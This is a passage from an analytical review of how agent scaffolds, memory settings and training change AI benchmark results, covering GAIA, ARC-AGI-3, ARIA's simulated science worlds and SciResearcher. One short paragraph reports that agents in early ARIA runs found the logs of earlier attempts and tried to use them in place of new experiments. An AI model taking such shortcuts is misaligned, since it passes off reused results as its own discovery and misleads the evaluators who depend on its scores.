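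The source of Haiku's gain is unclear. Unlike planner-then-executor, Planner-Actor-Rater lets the model revise its plan, check its answer and try again. Revising the plan might reflect better reasoning, but retrying after a rejected answer only adds a checker and another attempt. Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning mode off to control costs, so the scaffolds may have supplied some planning that the models would normally do themselves.

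### Whether a ranking of models survives a new scaffold

If interactions are common, the best model in one scaffold may not be the best in another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how often this matters from about 30,000 existing runs. Most came from a leaderboard of nine benchmarks that covers 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that separates the differences an examiner wants to measure from those caused by the particular questions or examiners. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the reliability is

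$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MS}}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_T n_S}}$$

where $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance between models, $\sigma^2_{MT}$ and $\sigma^2_{MS}$ are the interactions of model with task and with scaffold, $\sigma^2_e$ is the remaining variation, and $n_T$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. The scaffold's main effect doesn't appear, because a scaffold that lifts every model equally leaves their order unchanged.

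The term $\sigma^2_{MS}/n_S$ shrinks only when the experimenter adds scaffolds. Suppose $\sigma^2_M = 1$, $\sigma^2_{MT} = 1$, $\sigma^2_{MS} = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2_e = 3.3$. Fifty tasks in one scaffold give a reliability of 0.63, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Twenty-five tasks in each of two scaffolds give 0.74 with the same number of runs as the first design.

Across benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. Hardy and colleagues also estimated the agreement between model rankings obtained with two different scaffolds, which ranged from 0.151 to 0.852.

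So a leaderboard can reliably show which complete agent works best without reliably showing which model is best. The low figures are uncertain, though, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, which is very few for estimating an interaction. These coefficients are also shares of variance, so a low one can mean that the models performed similarly rather than that the scaffold had a large effect. And because the leaderboard rarely repeats a run, the analysis can't separate rerun noise from the effect of a scaffold that suits a particular model on a particular task.

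### Giving the agent instructions or a larger model

Wiedmann and colleagues crossed the base model with four other choices on their four science tasks, each of which comes with a specialist model. They varied the following:

- information: none, the name of the right specialist model, instructions for loading it, or a full recipe for the task
- written reasoning: none, discarded after each step, or kept in the history
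- verification: four strengths of instruction to check the answer
- time: 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- base model: three sizes of Qwen3.5, with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters

This gives 432 configurations per task. Information had the largest effect of the five, ahead of both time and model size.

That ranking looks like the reverse of what Ríos-García and colleagues found, but the two studies compared different models and scaffolds. Three sizes of one model family are probably closer in ability than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a full recipe is a much bigger change than a new format for tool calls. Either study could have produced the other's ranking with different models and scaffolds.

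The information effect is one of the clearest cases of better use of the base model. A recipe tells the agent which model to use and how, so an agent that scores higher with it has had less reasoning to do. The interactions also suggest better use. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Instructions to verify the answer had little effect on how the agents checked their work, but a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. A team that tested only longer runs, or only firmer instructions, could have concluded that its model had reached its limit.

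### Whether stronger models gain less

Many engineers expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve. Dan and colleagues' results fit that expectation. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, the two stronger models, but 7.5 for Inkling. Liu and Han found a similar contrast between Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B.

Some of this could be a ceiling effect. If a scaffold multiplied every model's odds of success by $e \approx 2.7$, a model that solves 50 percent of tasks would gain 23 points, but one that solves 90 percent would gain only 6. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 96 to 98 percent of the tasks, so their scores had little room to vary between scaffolds. They had more room on a subset of 51 hard tasks, and the pattern held. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of these tasks in every scaffold and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45, while Inkling solved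 between 21 and 32. The ceiling therefore doesn't explain everything, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

A larger set of models gives a weaker result. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, by the blogger micjm (2026), uses data from the software company Ramp, which ran coding models both in their developers' own scaffolds and in a generic one. For 13 models, the post compares the change in score between scaffolds with a general index of model intelligence. Less capable models tended to lose more in the generic scaffold, but the index explained only 30 percent of the variation, and the trend just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, although they have nearly the same index. The developers' own scaffolds also differ from one another, and several of the models share a developer, so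 a good scaffold from one company could look like an effect of intelligence.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found that the strongest model tested was sensitive to the scaffold too. An agent receives 20 requests in a row to change the same program, each in a new conversation, and succeeds if the final program passes every hidden test. Four models were run on 58 such chains, in the minimal mini-swe-agent and in three fuller scaffolds.

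| Chains completed, of 58 | mini-swe-agent | Codex CLI | OpenHands SDK | pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |

No fuller scaffold beat the minimal one with any model. Opus 5.5 lost between 7 and 14 percentage points, although it had plenty of room to improve. GPT-5.6-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash both scored 32 chains with the minimal scaffold, but in Codex CLI one lost 4 chains and the other 17, so a model's initial score did not predict how much it would lose. GLM-5.3-Flash broke working parts of the program far more often in the fuller scaffolds, which Cuadron and Gupta attribute to the model itself. Each combination ran only once, and seven of the twelve differences are compatible with zero, including two of the three for Opus, so the smaller losses may be noise.

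The GAIA study contains the most direct evidence against Starace's prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. At Level 1, the spread between the best and worst scaffold shrank as the Anthropic models became more capable, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, however, the spreads were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest for Opus.

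Those last three figures compare different pairs of scaffolds. Haiku's is the gap between the two planning scaffolds, while Sonnet's and Opus's are the gaps between Planner-Actor-Rater and ReAct. If Planner-Actor-Rater is compared with ReAct for every model, Opus still gains the most of the three, with 28 points against 22 for Sonnet and 19 for Haiku. But Gemini gained only 6 points and GPT-5.5 only 2, although both did better than Opus in ReAct. ReAct had different tools, and the Claude models may have done badly with its browser. The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools, and the difference between them was largest for Haiku, at 27.5 points, compared with 2.9 for Sonnet and 2.5 for Opus. This comparison can't show how much planning helps, though, because both scaffolds begin with a separate plan. Testing that would require running ReAct again with the same tools as the other two.

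### What the patterns imply about reasoning

Gains that shrink as models get stronger are compatible with both explanations, so a chart of gains against model strength would not distinguish them. If a scaffold elicits reasoning, the gain will fade as models start to reason that way unprompted. If it only repairs broken tool calls or resumes responses that were cut off, the gain will fade as models stop making those errors. GPT-OSS-120B's improvement with structured tool calling probably comes from fixing such errors.

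Gains that grow with model strength are no easier to interpret. A demanding procedure, such as planning an investigation and revising the plan, helps only a model that can carry out each step, so a larger gain for a stronger model might show that the model and scaffold reason well together. But the stronger model may just write better queries for a better search tool. Either could explain Opus's gain on GAIA.

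Differences between tasks are more informative. A repaired interface should help wherever the agent calls tools, as it did for GPT-OSS-120B in the procedural domains and retrosynthesis. A scaffold that improves reasoning should help most where the agent has to choose between hypotheses, which is where Claude did better in ReAct. To test this properly, an experimenter would run several models in three conditions (a single answer, a plain loop, and a loop that prescribes hypothesis testing). The experimenter would give both loops the same tools and budget, and report the gains separately for procedural and hypothesis-driven tasks. None of the crossed studies above includes all three conditions.

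## Gains from keeping the model's own memory: the ARC-AGI-3 case

Two scaffolds usually differ in several ways, as ReAct and the planning scaffolds did on GAIA. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has two official scaffolds that give a model the same games and no tools. They differ mainly in how much of the model's earlier work remains available to it, so comparing them comes close to measuring the effect of memory alone.

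ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, built it to test how well people and AI systems learn something unfamiliar. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a player who sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and who has to work out what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning. This requires forming hypotheses and testing them by acting. Later levels add new rules to the old ones. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that only the organisers run, and 55 private ones for a competition.

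The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent finishes it in $a$ actions, then, according to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026),

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25 percent, and an unfinished level earns nothing. *VISTA* (2026) adds that later levels carry more weight and that a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level, so an ordinary player can score well below 100 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

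### How a scaffold can stop a model from learning

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* specifies that in the Standard scaffold, the model replies with exactly one action at a time. The model can add visible notes, which stay in the history. Current models also reason before they reply, in text that the provider does not show to users. The Standard scaffold does not carry this text over to the next request.

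The Provider Adapter, the other official scaffold, uses the provider's own features for managing long conversations. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests (retained reasoning) and, when the history grows too long, replaces it with a summary (compaction).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the missing reasoning matters. Suppose that in one game the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to copy a picture.

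1. The model suspects that the bucket's direction decides where the paint lands. It presses the third button to see whether the bucket turns.
2. The bucket turns. The model can see this in the new grid, but its reasoning is gone, so it no longer knows what it was testing or what it meant to do next.
3. It works out the game again from the grids and may arrive at a different theory. If the right plan is three turns and a dip, the model has to think of the same plan four times in a row.
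4. When the history passes 175,000 characters, the scaffold deletes the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 grids. By the second level, the model may have lost the moves that showed what the third button does.

A model can avoid losing the rule by writing it into its notes, but it has to recognise which facts will matter later and repeat them before the old notes disappear. ARC Prize reworded the Standard prompt to invite such notes explicitly just before publishing *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, so scores from before the change are not strictly comparable with later ones.

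Forgetting is easy to mistake for bad reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs by two models that both scored below 1 percent. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect, then kept reconsidering whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize attributed this to the model's inability to condense its observations into a theory, but a model that loses its reasoning after every move could easily behave the same way.

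Memory would not have fixed every failure. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleports its character. It carried that belief into the second level and never recovered.

The visual format may also lower scores. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. People had no advantage in step efficiency on these versions, unlike on the original games. Some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text versions are inexact and give only a rough idea of how much the grids matter.

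### Scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Sol scored 13.3 percent in the official scaffold and 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and compaction, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports that each feature helped but gives a score only for the two together.

ARC Prize ran a larger comparison in September with OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it replies:

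| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

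ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the difference between 98.6 and 99.9 percent may well be noise. The gap between the scaffolds is far too large and consistent to be noise. Extra computation can't explain it either, because the Provider Adapter cost less at every setting and used 49 percent fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both scaffolds.

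The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the idea that retained reasoning accounts for most of the gain. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard scaffold by 34 points. If the no-reasoning setting really turns private reasoning off, there was none to keep, yet the adapter added 61.5 points. Compaction may account for most of the gain in that row, the setting may leave some hidden state in place, or the two scaffolds may differ in some other way.

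The Standard score is also lower with a little reasoning (17.5) than with none (35.2). This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in visible notes, which the Standard scaffold keeps. Two more conditions would help separate the effects of keeping reasoning and summarising history: one that keeps the reasoning but truncates old history, and one that drops the reasoning but summarises.

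### How much came from the new model

In the Standard scaffold at maximum effort, Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games and Astra scored 62.7 percent. Switching from Sol to Astra therefore added 54.9 points, more than the 35.9 points Astra gained from the Provider Adapter at the same effort.

Constantin notes that many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which credits the new model with the effect of the scaffold change as well as its own. Readers of ARC Prize's *Results* could make the same mistake, because it lists one score per model without naming the scaffold. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9 percent.

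Even the 54.9 points are hard to interpret. In the Standard scaffold, a model that writes better notes will score higher even if it is no better at working out the rules. Astra wrote unusually compact notes, recording objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented for each game, such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` for a sequence of moves. Testing Sol in the Provider Adapter on the same semi-private games would show how much of Astra's lead remains when neither model depends on its notes. Sol's 38.3 percent on the public games suggests that most of the lead would remain, though the public and semi-private games differ in difficulty.

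Budgets may also have differed. ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, and after Opus 4.8 exceeded this, the organisation announced a hard limit per game. All twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than $10,000. If the limit ended some of Sol's games early, part of its deficit came from a smaller budget.

Later models show the same gap between scaffolds. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a provider adapter and 70.3 percent in the Standard scaffold, and that Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 percent, respectively. Which model leads also depends on the scaffold. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2 percent, but its best score on any scaffold, 97.7 percent, is below GPT-6.2 Astra's.

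### The dispute over the right test

ARC Prize defends the Standard scaffold as one minimal interface for every provider. The scaffold supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to preserve, a task ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage. A shared interface also prevents a company from raising its score with a better scaffold and presenting the gain as a better model. The Provider Adapter makes comparisons between providers less controlled, because each provider's features work differently and outsiders cannot read the private reasoning that passes from one request to the next.

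OpenAI replies that its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and that its products run them that way. Deleting the reasoning tests the model under conditions that it was not trained for and that few users would choose. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but any of its API customers can turn on the two settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the main dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

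Chollet responded by ruling out scaffolds that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, while allowing general settings that every customer can use. He accepted that settings would then differ between providers, as long as providers report them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

OpenAI has the better case when the goal is to judge what a base model can work out. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so the comparison with people is fairer when the model also keeps its earlier reasoning. The Standard score has a narrower use, which is to compare how well models perform when they must write down everything they will need later.

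### What a gain from memory alone implies

Astra's gain counts as better use of a fixed model, but it differs greatly from a gain that comes from a look-up table. The Provider Adapter preserves only observations from the game and what the model itself produced during the run. No database supplied the rules, and no checker chose the best of many attempts.

The 98.6 percent is therefore evidence about the model, and the 35.9 points measure how much of its ability the Standard scaffold had failed to elicit. Memory alone would not have been enough, because a model that forms bad theories will remember them, as Opus 4.7 did with its theory about a teleporting click.

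Action counts support this reading. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. An agent that found solutions by trying everything would need far more actions than a person.

These results are good evidence that Astra can infer hidden rules and use them in games it has not seen. General scientific reasoning also requires dealing with noisy measurements and questions that may have no answer, whereas ARC Prize describes the games as deterministic and closed-ended, with a tightly bounded format. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It also acknowledges that some leakage of the semi-private games is possible because it sends them to outside providers, despite agreements not to retain the data.

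### Scaffolds that also run code

The interpretation changes when the scaffold lets the model run programs. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold with a sandbox for code, where Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

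Checking predictions this way looks much like scientific work, and the model wrote the programs itself. But a program can search thousands of routes that the model could not follow in its written reasoning, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Zeng and colleagues' scaffold, Schema, requires the model to write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against the recorded history and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3 percent in the Standard scaffold and 38.3 percent with restored memory.

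The additional 57 points reflect at least three changes: code execution, a prescribed method and extra attempts. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game at higher effort and kept the better score. ARC Prize has not verified their self-reported result.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the team behind the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, makes a similar claim for Claude Opus 5. It compares the 99.95 percent score with the model's official 30.16 percent and attributes the difference to the Strands scaffold. However, the two scores come from different games. Strands refers to 25 games, the size of the public set in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), whereas the official score is for the semi-private set.

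The choice of set probably can't explain a gap of 70 points, since ARC Prize regards differences of up to 15 points between the sets as normal. However, anyone can develop a scaffold on the public games. Strands also changed much more than memory. Its agent could search a complete log of the game, run shell commands and Python, and submit several actions at once, and it wrote 734 scripts. The developers reported the result themselves, and it covers the whole system, so it doesn't show what Opus 5 would score if the only change were keeping its reasoning.

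Some competition entries change the model's weights as well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, much like a scientist's notebook, and reports a best score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder also compressed and retrained the underlying open model, and used further-trained weights in one of the selected submissions. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score.

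Gains from adding advice written for particular games are the least informative, because a person has already done the reasoning. The technology site Noqta reports that ARC Prize tested Opus 4.6 in a scaffold built for specific public games, and that the model scored 97.1 percent on one game and 0 percent on another.

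## Testing whether the gain carries over to unfamiliar problems

A scaffold built for particular games, like the one ARC Prize tested with Opus 4.6, may be useless on others. A transfer test can detect this. The experimenter freezes the scaffold, applies it to domains its developers did not have in mind, and measures its gain over the bare model again.

The bare model has to be tested in the new domains too, because the agent's score alone can mislead. Suppose an agent scores 75 in the domain it was built for, where the bare model scores 50, a gain of 25 points. If the agent scores 80 in another domain where the bare model scores 79, the scaffold has added only one point there. But if the agent scores 35 in a much harder domain, where the bare model scores 10, the whole 25-point gain has carried over.

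A scaffold has to change somewhat when it moves to a new domain, because the domain has its own instruments. A fair test would let the new environment supply a description of the task and its tools, but add no instructions, worked examples or checkers. New data of the same kind is a weaker test. Smith tested the finished programs on held-out proteins, which showed how well the programs worked on more DNA sequences but not how well the scaffold would do on a different problem.

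### Problems with no answer to look up

A problem is unfamiliar only if its answer is not in the model's training data, on the web or in any file the agent can open. To test agents on such problems, experimenters can invent the rules of a simulated world, rename everything in a real data set, use unpublished measurements, or choose a problem that nobody has solved. But invented rules may resemble known ones, a model may recognise renamed data from its structure, and unpublished measurements are expensive to obtain. Unsolved problems have no answer key, so they work best in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed answer.

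One easy check is to ask the model for the answer before it uses any instrument. If it does better than chance, it already has some information about the answer.

Leaks can occur despite careful precautions. Rodionov ran his agents behind a restricted network connection with web search turned off, but a separate feature of the software still gave them access to a search tool. Agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 task runs. He discarded all five benchmark passes in which this happened, whether or not the search succeeded.

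### One instruction on three benchmarks

Rodionov tested whether a small change to a scaffold helps outside the benchmark that inspired it. His agent combines Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with a short controller script that resumes the conversation when Codex stops early. He used the same code, prompts and general tools on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 practical command-line tasks) and on 106 mazes from AGI Maze, where the agent has to find a treasure and an exit without seeing the map.

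Two versions of the agent differed in one instruction. The baseline told Codex to continue until it had completed the task. The other version told it to continue only while it could proceed confidently, and otherwise to stop and report the problem. The controller, rather than a person, responded to the report by reminding Codex of its goal, suggesting that it reread the task description if necessary, and letting it continue. Rodionov developed the second instruction on ARC-AGI-3 and did not use AGI Maze scores to choose it.

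| Change in score from the new instruction, in points | GPT-5.5, high effort | GPT-5.5, extra high | GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | +7.3 | +1.9 | +6.5 | +1.4 |
| AGI Maze, single mazes | +0.7 | +3.4 | +2.9 | +2.5 |
| AGI Maze, after tutorials | +2.5 | −0.2 | +3.1 | +5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +2.3 | −1.5 |

The score rose in seven of the eight maze comparisons, which is fair evidence that the instruction helps beyond ARC-AGI-3. But the gains are small, each average comes from two or three passes through a benchmark, and Rodionov does not claim statistical significance. On Terminal-Bench, the largest gain was six more successes in 267 attempts and the loss was four fewer, so the instruction may have had no effect there.

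The mazes are also fairly similar to the ARC-AGI-3 games. In both, the agent has to move around to discover hidden information and is rewarded for using few actions. Since both versions of the agent had a full scaffold, the experiment measures the transfer of one instruction, not of everything the scaffold adds to a bare model.

### A rule the agent already had

Rodionov then compared the general agent with one he had built for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent sorts its observations by level and attempt, must keep a written model of the game, and uses a script for resets. None of this supplies rules or solutions for a particular game, and the general agent could have organised its work in the same way.

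To test one of these differences on its own, he added only the scripted reset to the general agent. Every agent already had instructions in its task description to reset after losing a game and to avoid resetting at other times. In the new version, the agent must leave resets to the controller.

| ARC-AGI-3 score (cost in millions of weighted tokens) | GPT-5.5, high effort | GPT-5.5, extra high | GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum |
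|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent, baseline | 27.6 (9.4) | 50.5 (16.1) | 70.8 (16.3) | 89.6 (15.3) |
| Stop and report | 34.9 (14.2) | 52.4 (20.2) | 77.3 (16.6) | 91.0 (18.0) |
| Stop and report, scripted reset | 45.9 (42.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 84.6 (18.4) | 93.3 (18.9) |
| Specialised agent | 53.2 (64.1) | 71.1 (63.6) | 92.2 (27.0) | 97.9 (26.3) |
| Share of the gap that the scripted reset recovers | 60% | 48% | 49% | 34% |

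The script gave the agent no new facts about the games, which suggests that the gain came from better control over a fixed model. But with GPT-5.5, the script raised the cost two- to threefold, so the extra computation could explain much of the gain. With GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, the script added 7.3 points for 11 percent more cost, which makes better control the more likely explanation.

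Rodionov does not choose between the two explanations. Cost and score rose together at every step from the baseline to the specialised agent. Some of the higher cost may result from success, since an agent that reaches more levels has more left to play. Giving the baseline the specialised agent's token budget, and a way to use it, would help to separate the two explanations.

Relevant practice did not reliably help either. In the tutorial condition, the agent played seven mazes with open maps before facing the target maze in the same conversation. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores by 2.4 to 8.5 points. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by just over 2 points at extra-high effort. At maximum effort, the baseline lost 1.3 points and the other version gained 1.4. The longer history may have distracted GPT-5.5, the weaker model, or the model may have learned habits that work only with a visible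 map. Either way, a scaffold that stores experience from old tasks may not help with new ones.

### Hidden rules and fictitious instruments

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a test much closer to science than games or terminal tasks are. The test, built at ARIA, a British agency that funds research, has five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, and three to six fictitious instruments for acting on the world or measuring it. ARIA has not published the rules, to keep them out of the training data of future models.

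The agent, Albert, divides the research among several roles. An Explorer takes the first measurements. A Theorist proposes competing hypotheses and experiments to test them, a Director chooses one experiment, and a Technician carries it out without changing the plan. The cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory. After 24 hours, the Director has to submit the best theory so far. A Chronicler condenses the log when it approaches the model's context limit.

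Rowstron and Chadha tested Gemini and GPT models, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer models generally found more rules. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics, and there were some rules there that no model found.

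The scoring is generous. Each model had three runs in each world, and only its best run counted. If a model had an independent 50 percent chance of finding each of five rules, it would find 2.5 per run on average, but the best of its three runs would average about 3.4. False rules are not penalized either, so a theory with three correct rules and two invented ones scores the same as one with only the three correct rules. Separate GPT and Gemini graders agreed on the scores, and people checked many of them.

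Even so, finding all five rules of an unfamiliar chemistry is substantial evidence that the model and scaffold together can discover things by experiment, because the rules would be hard to find by recalling facts or guessing. The uneven results across worlds are evidence against a general ability that works equally well everywhere, although the worlds may differ in difficulty.

The Albert scaffold's contribution is unknown because every model worked inside it. Albert prescribes the steps that define scientific reasoning. Running the models in a plain loop with the same instruments, time limit and number of runs would show whether they take those steps unprompted. Without that comparison, the improvement from older to newer models is better evidence about the models than about the scaffold.

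Rowstron and Chadha compared additions to Albert on a different task. The agent had to find a good alloy by adjusting 40 ingredients, using noisy measurements, and each experiment after the first 15 incurred a penalty. In the simplest version, Albert could only call the instruments. Other versions let it write code, use advice from earlier runs, or do both. A filter removed exact ingredient values from that advice, so Albert could reuse strategies but not answers.

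Over 50 runs of each configuration, the additions brought surprisingly little automatic benefit. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Many of Gemini's runs failed or ran for a long time because it wrote optimisers too large for the sandbox. With both code and memory, GPT-5.4 needed only about 22.5 experiments. But the alloy task doesn't require the agent to discover a law, so it can't supply the comparison missing from the five worlds.

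In the project's early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to use them instead of doing new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha then isolated the runs from one another. It may be sensible for an agent to use another run's results, but its score then no longer measures independent discovery.

### Training scaffold behaviour into the weights

So far the base model has stayed fixed. Developers can also train a model on traces of an agent at work, so that it searches, plans and calls tools with less prompting. Any gain may then come from something new the model learned in training, rather than from better use of a fixed model.

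Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SciResearcher*, did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their system browses academic sources and writes biology and chemistry questions, some conceptual and some requiring calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through training questions as an agent, and the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate its successful attempts. They then trained Qwen3-8B on its own attempts with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final result. They used the same scaffold before and after training and did not change the weights of the parts that browse the web and analyse files.

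| Model in the same scaffold | Correct on HLE-Bio/Chem-Gold, of 149 | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 12 | 8.05 |
| After imitating Claude's traces | 19 | 12.75 |
| After reinforcement learning | 29 | 19.46 |

HLE-Bio/Chem-Gold is a set of very difficult questions with expert-verified answers. The 11.4-point gain on this set is about three times its standard error if we treat the two scores as independent samples. Scores also rose by 13.0 points on a set of hard biology questions and by 14.5 on questions about the therapeutic literature. These gains come from new weights, not the scaffold.

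Qwen3-32B, a larger relative tested with fixed weights, answered 8 of the 149 questions correctly without the scaffold and 16 with it. In the same scaffold, the trained small model did better overall than this untrained model four times its size, though the larger model stayed slightly ahead on the hard biology questions.

After training, the small model also took more steps and called its tools more often. On the hardest benchmark, it took more steps after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone. The gain could therefore reflect better reasoning or a greater tendency to keep searching. To tell these apart, an experimenter would run the old and new weights both with and without the scaffold. If the new weights help only when tools are available, the model has mainly learned to use tools, rather than something that also works without them. The study has no score for the trained model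 without the scaffold, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the training may not carry over to other scaffolds.

Training of this kind can make a scaffold look less useful. Suppose a bare model scores 30 and an agent built on it scores 50. If training then teaches the model to plan the way the scaffold's prompts specified, the bare model may score 45 while the agent still scores 50. The scaffold's apparent gain falls from 20 points to 5. A developer's latest "bare" model may already include much of what an older scaffold supplied, so a scaffold gain measured on one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

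### Proofs that nobody could have looked up

The mathematical proofs of 2026 meet the novelty requirement better than any benchmark. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers and confirmed that the steps are valid.

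Alpöge's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how he and Claude divided the work. He had them combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with tens of astonishing steps, including choosing how long a certain chain of constructions should be.

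The proof was new, but some of the ideas it built on were already public. Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's, which settles a related hypothesis in another part of number theory. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Claude therefore started from a promising direction that a specialist had helped to choose, though building on earlier work is normal in mathematics and doesn't mean that Claude simply looked the proof up.

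Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof required extensive human guidance and that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's account supports the first claim. Testing the second would require giving Claude only the problem statement, with the same computing budget and no mathematician, and nobody appears to have done this.

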